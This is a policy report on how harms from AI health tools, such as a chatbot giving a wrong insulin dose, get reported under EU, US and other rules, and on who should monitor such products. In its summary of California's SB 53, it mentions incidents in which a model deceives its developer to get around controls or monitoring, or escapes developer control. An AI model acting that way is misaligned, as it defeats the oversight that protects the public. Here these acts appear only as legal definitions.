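Medical devices remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. The European Parliament had proposed taking all products with their own safety laws out of most of the AI Act, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the final text did this only for machinery. The device reform still before Parliament would narrow the AI Act's reach over medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must decide which of the Act's requirements to limit where device law gives equal protection. It may limit the rules in Article 25 but not those in Articles 26, 72 and 73.

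The duties in Articles 25 and 26 now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to the separate list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the Omnibus also postponed the duties to monitor systems and report incidents. The amended timetable defers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but these duties are in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to Chapter IX. Read literally, they have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* supports this reading and concludes that the Omnibus brought these duties forward for devices. The original Act delayed the high-risk classification of devices "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new wording leaves out the reference to obligations.

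This reading is right about the wording but has almost no practical effect. Article 6, which classifies devices as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Article 111 also exempts a high-risk system from everything in the Act except the list of banned practices if the system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to it, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Articles 72 and 73 therefore do not yet apply to a device that goes on sale in 2026 or 2027, and may never apply if its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

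The exemption matters for devices built on general-purpose models. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act says that any significant change to a system's design after the start date brings the full set of duties, but it does not say whether a new version of the underlying model counts. If a new version counts, a model developer's routine update could bring a device under the Act without any action by the device's manufacturer. Otherwise, a manufacturer could replace the most important component of its product several times and remain exempt.

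Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft guidance to Article 73 until November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the Commission's page still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. The delay does little harm for devices, given the new dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans under Article 72.

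The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of supervising AI systems that come from the same company or group as their underlying model, except medical devices. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT's health feature in Europe as long as the feature was not a medical device. If it became one, national authorities would take over.

### California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report four kinds of "critical safety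 incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

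A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

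The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the Office. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

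New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's. Developers will have to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

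The United States has no federal equivalent. The news site Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress in early December, none of which had become law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### Does one harmed patient count?

All these laws are mainly meant to catch large-scale or catastrophic harm. The US laws would not cover a single patient given a wrong insulin dose, but the wording of the EU law suggests that it would.

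The woman who asks a chatbot what to inject, takes 40 units instead of 14 and has a seizure appears to have suffered a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), includes an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to a person's health. Harm to one person is enough, and "indirectly" seems to cover harm that resulted from her own decision to inject the dose. Article 73 does not apply, because the chatbot is not high-risk, but Article 55 applies to the model whatever product it is in. If the model has systemic risk, its developer would apparently have to report the incident to the AI Office.

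The literal reading, under which a single seizure can be reportable, seems stronger, though the developer could raise two serious objections. It could object that the definition covers AI systems while Article 55 concerns models. It could also argue that one seizure is not systemic, and that every commitment in the code of practice must be read in light of the code's aim of controlling systemic risk. But under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's introductory text, developers should report when the use of such a model "causes a serious incident", and the incident itself need not be systemic. Samwald and colleagues also set deadlines for the death of "a person" and for serious harm to "a person's health", which would be odd if only mass harm counted.

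The European Commission could settle the matter but has not clearly done so. Its draft guidance on Article 73 (European Commission, 2025) leaves out reports by model developers. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a separate template for developers, based on the information that the code requires.

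Even on the literal reading, the code's deadlines start only when the developer learns that its model was involved in the seizure. The searches that signatories agree to make would probably find a death reported in the newspapers, but probably not a night in hospital with low blood sugar. Unlike European device law, the AI Act does not require reports of near misses, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm.

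California's SB 53 would exclude the woman's case even without the threshold of 50 people. Two of the law's four kinds of incident require only one death or injury, but they also require tampering with the model's weights or a loss of control, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer in ordinary use involves neither. More injuries would not change the result. Suppose an upstream update made a model confuse two brands of insulin, and 200 people were hospitalized before anyone noticed. Their injuries might not count as a single incident. Even if they did, a mistaken answer is not a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime such as assault, and the model did not evade anyone's control. The developer would have no duty to report the injuries under SB 53, and probably none under New York's similar definitions.

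## How a harmful answer gets reported

Suppose the woman with diabetes has a seizure from low blood sugar, goes to hospital and recovers. Whether anyone outside the hospital learns that an AI model was involved depends largely on which of the four tools gave her the wrong dose.

### The wrong dose, tool by tool

The dosing app misheard a blood sugar reading and raised her insulin dose over several nights. She or her family would notice the seizure first, though they might blame it on a skipped dinner. Emergency staff would measure her blood sugar and ask about her insulin, but they would suspect the app only if someone told them it had set the dose. A US hospital that suspects the app must tell the manufacturer. In Europe, national law decides whether the hospital must tell anyone. Once the manufacturer learns of the seizure, even from the patient herself, it must inform the regulator. It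 can also compare the app's log with the recording of her voice, if it kept one. The developer of the language model finds out only if the manufacturer tells it.

The AI scribe wrote "40" where the doctor had said "fourteen". A pharmacist is well placed to notice the error, because the old prescription for 14 units may still be in the record. But the doctor signed the note, so the hospital will probably record a prescribing error in its incident system. American device law requires no report, because the scribe is not a device. The hospital may complain to the product maker, which may add a check on doses, and the matter can end there. In the EU, the maker has to report the patient's seizure only if the scribe counts as a device.

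If a junior doctor prescribes 40 units because a chatbot converted the dose wrongly, a nurse might question the dose before giving it. Otherwise, the ward might discover the error only when the patient's condition worsens overnight. The hospital would investigate the prescription, but only the doctor knows about the chatbot and may prefer not to mention it. Some US states require hospitals to report serious medication errors, but the hospital would probably report only that a doctor converted a dose wrongly.

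If the patient asked the chatbot herself, the emergency department may record only that she took too much insulin. The developer is most likely to find out if she goes back to the same conversation and types what happened. Even then, the developer may never learn of the seizure unless it searches conversations for such messages.

| Source of the wrong dose | Who probably notices | US: who must report under device or AI law | EU: who must report under device or AI law | Where the trail probably ends |
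|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing app | Patient, family, emergency staff | Hospital to manufacturer, 10 working days; manufacturer to FDA, 30 calendar days | Manufacturer to national authority, 15 days (10 if the harm was unanticipated) | The regulator's database |
| Hospital scribe | Pharmacist, nurse, next prescriber | Nobody | Manufacturer, as for the app, if the scribe is a device | The hospital's incident file or the product maker's support desk |
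| Chatbot on the doctor's phone | Nurse, ward pharmacist | Nobody | Model developer to AI Office, 15 days, on a literal reading of the AI Act | The hospital's incident file |
| Patient's own chatbot | Patient, family, emergency staff | Nobody | Model developer to AI Office, 15 days, on the same reading | The emergency department's notes |

Under the literal reading, the model developer would also have European duties for the app and the scribe if its model has systemic risk.

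If a patient died after a harmful answer from the app, a US hospital would have to tell the FDA as well as the app's manufacturer. Device law and AI law would still not require anyone to report a death involving the scribe or either chatbot.

### What the FDA's database contains

Of the four American cases, then, only the one involving the dosing app should reach MAUDE, the FDA's device database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the database's reports on AI. It linked 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

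That is a small number. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) retrieved 8,617 reports about one type of catheter that removes blood clots. The comparison is crude, since doctors use these catheters on very sick people and a broken catheter is hard to miss. But software errors are hard to notice, which is part of the problem.

The reports on AI devices are also concentrated in a few products. A bioMérieux instrument that identifies microbes and the Dario glucose monitor, which patients use with an app, account for 594 of the 943. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But their breakdown by product type contradicts the 98%. Its four largest categories together contain 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices could account for more than that.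 Reports on AI devices may therefore be no more concentrated than reports on other devices.

Many reports leave out basic facts, and the gaps are wider for AI devices than for devices generally:

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
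| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers can't always get details missing from a report afterwards. Dario's maker noted in one report that a user had refused to help it troubleshoot, and in another that a user never replied.

The form is poorly suited to software. It sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the AI reports are malfunctions. Both deaths involved Dario users, and in each case the person reporting it gave no reason to think the monitor had caused it. One injury report concerned HeartFlow, software that models blood flow to the heart. A patient received a false negative result and later needed urgent treatment, but the company traced the error to one of its human analysts.

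Some faults never appear in a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show the device is wrong, because it allowed a 20% chance of that result. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is wrong, but no individual report would reveal this. Similarly, one mistaken "40" in the scribe's notes could come from a mumbled word, and only a comparison of many notes with their recordings would show that the model often confuses "fourteen" with "forty".

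The form can record some software problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grouped FDA reports and European safety notices under international problem codes, including one for software and one for wrong output. It found software problems for 38 devices and output problems for 26. But the code for wrong output doesn't distinguish an invented symptom from a misheard number.

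Most AI medical devices have no safety reports. Ren and colleagues studied 903 that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Only 52 had a report in MAUDE, and 826 had neither a MAUDE report nor a safety notice in any of 18 European countries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found 489 reports, all about 36 devices, which made up 5.2% of its sample.

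The recalls suggest that a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and about half of those (22) had no report or notice in either source. Ren and colleagues may have missed some reports because they searched by company and device name, and manufacturers may have found some faults themselves before anyone complained.

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, Hardian Health, a regulatory consultancy, found no reports or recalls for ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, and one report for an insulin-dosing tool, EndoTool SubQ. Hardian considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, the devices never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It settles on the last, because even an algorithm that is right 95% of the time is wrong 5% of the time. Not every wrong output is reportable,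 and Babic and colleagues found two reports in one of the ten categories, software that flags urgent scans, but two reports hardly change the conclusion.

A long list of reports can be a good sign. The maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, filed more than 90 reports about small issues that it resolved without a recall, according to Hardian. Nobody can turn these counts into a failure rate, because MAUDE does not record how often people use each device. The data in Babic's and Ren's studies end before the FDA cleared UpDoc, so they contain little direct evidence about general-purpose models.

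### Why people do not report

Clinicians underreported adverse events long before AI arrived. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that more than 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records are never officially reported. The figure covers errors of every kind, including missed diagnoses and infections, so it is only a rough guide to device reporting. The unreported share may be even higher for chatbots, because the estimate counts only documented harm, and a question that a junior doctor asks a chatbot on a phone usually leaves nothing in the patient's record.

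*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, gives three reasons device problems go unreported. Staff do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, and work in a culture where people don't report. All three apply to the scribe. The 40 looks like a doctor's mistake, the hospital may have told nobody where to send complaints about AI, and the doctor who signed the note has reason to keep quiet.

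Reporting can also miss tools that are useless. Babic and colleagues point out that if doctors find that an AI triage tool gives bad advice, they may ignore it. Nobody is hurt, so nobody files a report, and the next hospital to buy the tool doesn't learn about the problem.

### Other channels

In Britain, people can report directly to the device regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* tells organizations that use digital health tools to send safety concerns to three places: their own risk-management process, the developer and Yellow Card. Yellow Card is a stronger channel than most because the MHRA can take up a fault with the manufacturer. But the scheme's device reports cover only medical devices, including medical software and AI, so a patient's complaint about an ordinary chatbot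 may fall outside the MHRA's powers.

Norway has a reporting route that starts from the incident rather than the product. The Norwegian Directorate of Health directs both health workers and patients to one national website, melde.no, to report incidents in the health service. It also advises organizations to adapt their internal incident systems to capture AI-related events. Even one question on the form about whether anyone used an AI tool could reveal the use of an AI scribe. It might also reveal the use of a chatbot on a doctor's phone, if the doctor answered honestly.

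American hospitals can report confidentially to patient safety organizations, which collect accounts of errors and look for patterns. A 2005 federal law keeps most of this material out of lawsuits. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has expanded its network for reporting device problems to include AI and has begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, is looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. ECRI can warn hospitals about a fault but cannot order a company to correct it.

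AI incident databases have a broader scope but even less power. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from the public and relies heavily on press coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws on news reports. It has also published a common reporting framework, a list of details that governments and others could use to make their incident reports comparable. These databases help researchers and policymakers follow trends, but they would probably miss the woman's seizure, and their operators have no duty to investigate individual cases.

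The feedback button in a chatbot is the easiest channel. It typically sends the developer a rating, the conversation and perhaps a comment, so it reaches the one company that can retrain the model. But people press it when an answer looks bad, and a harmful dose of 40 units may look reasonable until several hours later. The developer also can't tell from a thumbs-down whether anyone was hurt. Regulators and other companies that use the same model normally see none of this feedback.

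### Proposals for a better channel

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event reporting as a critical first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of AI regulation, and uses medicine as one example to follow. The FDA's experience suggests that copying medicine's existing reporting forms would not be enough.

*From model failure to system harm* proposes that an AI incident report include the product and its version, the intended use, the clinical setting, the input, the output and how uncertain the output was. It should also cover what the user did next, what happened to the patient, which patient group was affected, whether the problem came back and how it was corrected. Where possible, the report should state how often people use the product, so that others can estimate the incident rate. For the scribe, these details would distinguish a mistake in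 the audio from one in the draft, and show that a doctor had signed the draft. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, a paper for patients and clinicians, includes a ready-made form for reporting incidents and near misses.

A nurse at the end of a shift is unlikely to fill in a dozen fields, and many reports already lack a date. Software could supply most of the technical details. Hardian wants product makers to build in a one-click button for reporting problems, and wants the FDA to let these buttons fill in its forms directly. The clinician would then only have to add what happened to the patient. This seems the most practical of the proposals, but it depends on the product maker knowing which version of the model produced the answer. If the maker rents the model from another developer, that developer may have to supply the information.

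Babic and colleagues would also have manufacturers report to the FDA every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. Each report would describe significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. The manufacturer would also check whether similar patients get similar answers. These reports could expose faults that no single case reveals. Babic and colleagues concede that "substantial" changes are hard to define and suggest that manufacturers report when in doubt. However, a manufacturer may not know about an upstream update and so could not report it.

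Near misses could supply far more evidence than injuries do. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a review of FDA reports on health IT in which only 11% of incidents were associated with harm or death, so a channel that accepted only those would miss the other 89%. But doctors correct small mistakes in notes drafted by language models every day, and if every correction counted as a near miss, there would be too many reports to read. The FDA already receives about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates. Hardian suggests that hospitals audit their AI tools and report errors in aggregate, which would limit the number of reports and also show how many outputs were checked, a figure that is now missing and is needed to calculate an error rate. A hospital could report, for example, that it had checked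 2,000 notes and found nine wrong doses, and send full details only of the dangerous ones.

Protected or no-fault reporting would address the fear of blame. US device rules already state that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault, but a lawyer can still use it as a lead. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns companies that easier access to FDA data may prompt plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups to run their own analyses and misread the results. The firm advises companies that face such claims, but the worry is fair, since the reports can contain unverified allegations. But if reports were confidential, patients and hospitals could not see them when choosing a product, and outsiders like Babic and colleagues could not have shown how weak the system is. Regulators could publish the counts and the type of fault without revealing who reported it.

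Causation is harder to settle, because the woman's seizure might have been caused by the wrong dose, a missed meal, another drug or a combination of these. Babic and colleagues would like someone independent to investigate serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. That would make the database more accurate but delay warnings, perhaps past the legal deadlines. It would be better to file on suspicion and investigate afterwards, then let the investigator mark the original report as confirmed or mistaken.

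A shared entry point for reports would help people who don't know whether their tool is a device, which must include most patients. The FDA has built part of one. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform intended to replace seven databases and publish reports in real time. Morgan Lewis notes that the platform leaves the duty to report unchanged. The FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May, but in July *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still described MAUDE as receiving monthly updates. The platform serves products that the FDA regulates, so reports about scribes and general chatbots don't properly belong there.

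The fragmentation is worse across borders. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators as of May 2025. Most did not label AI devices as such, and a product could have different names in different countries. The EU had no working public database of incidents, so each country kept its own. The paper calls for regulators to link their databases, which would let a French authority see that an American hospital had already reported the same fault.

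Linking the records would make privacy harder to protect. A report on a chatbot is useful only if it includes the conversation, and a patient may have typed in her name, her medications and a lot about her family. She may be identifiable even without her name. The FDA says its new system uses AI to redact reports, but redacting her old prescription would also remove the explanation for the wrong dose. An entry point could keep the full conversation for investigators and pass on only a short description.

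The FDA may not be able to impose all this on its own. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the monitoring ideas in the agency's August discussion paper may require new legal authority. The discussion paper also leaves open which generative AI tools count as devices, as Covington points out. Unless Congress or the FDA settles that question, a better form for device reports would do little to help the patient who asked a chatbot what to inject.

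## The case for making vendors responsible

Associations of American doctors and hospitals mostly want the companies that sell AI products to monitor those products. In October, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that these groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argued that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it. They were responding to the FDA's August discussion paper, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

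### What doctors and hospitals want

The first argument is that product makers know more about their products than hospitals do. A product maker chose the model, wrote its instructions and tested the result, so it has some idea where the product is likely to fail, while a hospital sees mainly the output. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, told the FDA in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that the "black box" nature of many AI systems makes it harder for hospitals to find flaws in them.

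Vendors also have far more data than any one hospital. Suppose an AI scribe gets an insulin dose wrong in one note out of every 10,000, and a hospital produces 2,000 notes a month. The hospital would see the error about once every five months, and its staff would probably blame the doctor each time. A vendor with 100 such customers would have about 20 cases a month, enough to notice that the scribe often writes "fourteen" as "40", provided the vendor compares drafts with recordings.

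Vendors also control repairs, while a hospital can do little more than switch the scribe off. The vendor earns the revenue and can spread the cost of one monitoring team over all its customers, while 100 hospitals working separately would pay for much the same work 100 times. The American Hospital Association wrote that the companies that sell AI tools must be responsible for the tools' "ongoing integrity". It added that some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of these hospitals have not adopted AI tools.

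The letter answered a September 2025 FDA request for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. The request's topics included monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The hospitals asked for standards that would set performance measures for vendors, set the thresholds at which vendors must investigate further, and require vendors to keep users informed. Monitoring would range from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on risk.

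They also wanted the FDA's adverse event form to record whether an algorithm had been stable and whether the patients it was used on differed from the people in its training data. In return, they suggested that the FDA let a company with a detailed monitoring plan seek clearance for several uses of a device in fewer applications. Vendors often pass application fees on to hospitals, so hospitals would save money too.

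In the same letter, the hospitals asked the FDA not to apply the new standards to administrative tools or to the decision support software that Congress excluded from device law. They said such software often addresses a particular problem for a short period, perhaps six months, and extra requirements could delay it. But this request is hard to reconcile with their black-box argument, which applies just as strongly to a language model that converts insulin doses for a doctor. If the FDA agreed to both requests, vendors would have no new duty to monitor that converter, and probably none to monitor the scribe. The work would fall to hospitals, some of which say they cannot do it.

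Other medical groups took similar positions. The American College of Surgeons supported monitoring but wanted vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians, to do it, according to MedTech Dive's account of the more than 100 comments on the 2025 request. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The American Hospital Association sent the FDA further recommendations on the discussion paper on October 19, 2026, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

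### What companies answered

Companies mostly accepted that manufacturers should monitor their devices, but objected to new rules about how to do it. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, told the FDA in 2025 that the existing quality system rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. The device maker Olympus also preferred the existing rules.

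That answer is weaker for AI than for most devices. Lenz points out that under the quality system rules, a design change prompts a manufacturer to verify a released product again. A language model's performance can drift even when the manufacturer hasn't changed its design, so the rules may need updating.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association distinguished models that keep learning from new data, which might need special monitoring, from "locked" models, which may need none after release. A general-purpose model fits neither description well, because it may stay fixed for months and then change overnight when its developer releases a new version. A locked model can also perform worse without changing, for instance if a dosing app tested mainly on native English speakers becomes popular with people who have strong accents.

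The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, responded to the 2026 paper in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warning that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. It wanted monitoring and other requirements to rise gradually with risk, because a sharp boundary would tempt companies to design around it. It also wanted the FDA to work with industry to develop standards for evaluating devices. The Chamber's members include device makers, model developers and health systems, so it had little reason to argue that any one of these groups should bear the whole duty.

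The Consumer Technology Association conceded in a letter to the FDA that there are few established ways to decide who should monitor generative AI tools in health care, or how. It asked for guidance specific to generative AI but no burdensome mandates, and suggested partnerships between the FDA, developers and health care organizations. Such partnerships could help write the standards, but they would not settle who has to act when a product starts giving wrong doses.

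### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's 30-page paper of August 18, 2026 contains 26 questions. In it, the FDA first proposes to place risk on a grid. One axis is how independently a product acts. At the low end, a product gives information without telling anyone what to do, such as a risk score for heart disease. Next are products that tell a person what to do, then those that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally those that act fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

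In the FDA examples that Innolitics gives, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the product only supplies information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating, and a product for patients might rate higher than the same product for doctors, because patients are less able to check the answer. The Chamber objects to a general presumption that products for patients are riskier. But it agrees that a tool recommending an immediate change in medication carries more risk than one that gathers points for a future appointment, so an insulin app would also rank high on the Chamber's test.

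In the paper's most important proposal for monitoring, the FDA considers whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after release. The range of possible questions and answers may be too large to test in advance, so some faults will appear only in use.

Innolitics, whose founder has been urging the FDA since 2024 to make this trade, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, months before launch. A company also has to pay for that study before it has any sales, while it can pay for monitoring out of revenue. Innolitics sells this kind of work to device companies, but its point about timing is sound, because a study of an earlier version is weak evidence about the model that patients use today.

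But patients would bear more of the uncertainty. If a company discovers only through monitoring that its app mishears blood sugar readings, some people may already have taken wrong doses. The trade is therefore easier to accept for a product whose mistakes are mild and quickly noticed than for one that sets insulin doses. It also depends on active checks, since the FDA's existing reports would miss many faults. And the FDA would need a way to stop sales promptly if a company neglected the monitoring it had promised.

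The FDA has suggested such a trade before. Its guidance on weighing benefits and risks allows remaining questions about a device's effectiveness to be answered with data gathered after release, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. A new pilot program, TEMPO, goes further. MedTech Dive reports that the program exempts participating companies from premarket authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone.

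#### Three ways to monitor

The FDA names three methods, which companies could combine and which would vary with a device's risk. In periodic re-benchmarking, the company repeats its premarket tests and checks that the device still meets the same thresholds. The proposed tests would include dose calculations, unit conversions, accents, and whether the device gives consistent answers when someone rephrases a question. If the company ran such a test daily, an insulin app that began to confuse 115 with 150 might fail it within a day. But a fixed test cannot show that patients have started asking about topics the test doesn't cover.

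Independent clinicians can also review a sample of real inputs and outputs, which can reveal unexpected uses and errors that test writers did not anticipate. But ruling out rare errors takes a large sample. If reviewers check 300 outputs and find no dangerous errors, the true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 outputs without finding one. Few companies could afford to have doctors read that many every month.

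The remaining method is to track drift in performance. A dosing app's maker could track the share of logged readings that patients correct. If that share doubled in a week, the maker would know something had changed but not what. The cause could be a new version of the model, a noisy microphone on a popular phone, or an influx of patients whose accents the app handles badly. Drift tracking takes little effort and can cover every conversation, so it makes a good alarm, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

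The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. Innolitics suggests that experts might label 1,000 outputs and use them to train a language model to judge the next 9,000. Under the FDA's paper, the judge in tests before release would be independent of both the device maker and the model developer, even when the judge is itself a language model. The same rule would make sense after release, because a judge built on the model it is checking could easily misread the same abbreviation and approve the wrong dose.

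#### An open question about duties and powers

The FDA has not decided that vendors should do all of this. It asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The paper is not guidance and is not binding, and the FDA leaves open whether existing law would permit the approaches it describes. Formal policy could be months or years away. Covington compares the paper with the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions, approving the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorized them.

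There are also few products to learn from. In September, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device. The spokesperson was apparently not counting UpDoc's app, whose language model does not set the dose.

### When the developer changes the model

So far "vendor" has covered both the company that builds the product and the company that trains the model. The case for vendor responsibility is strongest when one company does both. When they are separate companies, neither has all the knowledge and control that the case relies on.

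Under the approach in the FDA's paper, the product maker would have to show that the "final user-facing device" works when configured as patients will use it. This is sensible because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. But it places the burden of proof on a company that may not know when the model, the most important component of its product, changes.

Suppose a developer releases an update to its model. The new version is more fluent and makes fewer mistakes overall, but it logs "one fifteen" as 150 more often than the old one. The maker of the dosing app has not changed its own code, so its records show no design change. The first sign of the problem might be that a patient's dose keeps rising.

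Arnold & Porter describes a range of FDA options for controlling changes, from having the manufacturer only document a change in its own quality system to requiring it to get the FDA's permission first. Between these, a predetermined change control plan could cover some changes, with the manufacturer repeating its original tests on the modified device. All of these options assume that the manufacturer knows about the change, so the FDA asks how manufacturers can detect outside updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls.

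The most direct control is to fix the model version, often called pinning. The developer keeps a particular version available, and the product maker's software requests that version every time. The maker can then test a new version privately and switch when satisfied. In the example above, the maker could have caught the misheard readings before any patient used the update. Pinning also preserves the version that made an error, which helps investigators.

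A pinned model still has its old faults, however, and developers eventually retire old versions because running them costs money. Retirement may force a product maker to switch models before it has finished testing. The maker can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained model for download, on its own servers. Nobody else can then update the model, but the maker must run it securely.

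A notice clause requires the developer to announce changes in advance, but its usefulness depends on how it defines a change. A developer may adjust a safety filter without changing the model, and the filter could begin blocking legitimate questions about insulin. A useful clause would therefore cover anything that can alter the output and allow enough time for retesting. Innolitics advises device companies to negotiate both pinning and notice now. A large hospital software company may get them, but a start-up that buys access on standard terms has much less bargaining power.

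A product maker can also check for model changes itself. Innolitics asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect when a cloud company changed its model without warning. Nightly testing needs no cooperation from the developer, but the test must be large. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and an update raises that to 2%. On a 200-question test, the expected number of errors rises from two to four. But the old model would also make four or more errors about one night in seven, so the maker could not tell much from a single bad result. On a 2,000-question test, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, and the old model would be very unlikely to make 40 errors by chance.

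Even a good nightly test finds an unannounced update only after patients may have used the updated model. Pinning the model version, with a contract clause that requires notice of changes, is better protection, and the test is a useful check on whether the developer keeps its promises.

### Would a developer open its files?

The FDA's other idea is a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" ("foundation model" is the FDA's term for a general-purpose model). A developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to how the FDA handles drug capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to share its ingredients with every drug company, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

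According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to describe:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- its known failures in health care and its results for different groups of people
- its safeguards and the availability of audit logs
- the developer's commitments to give notice of updates

The file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes.

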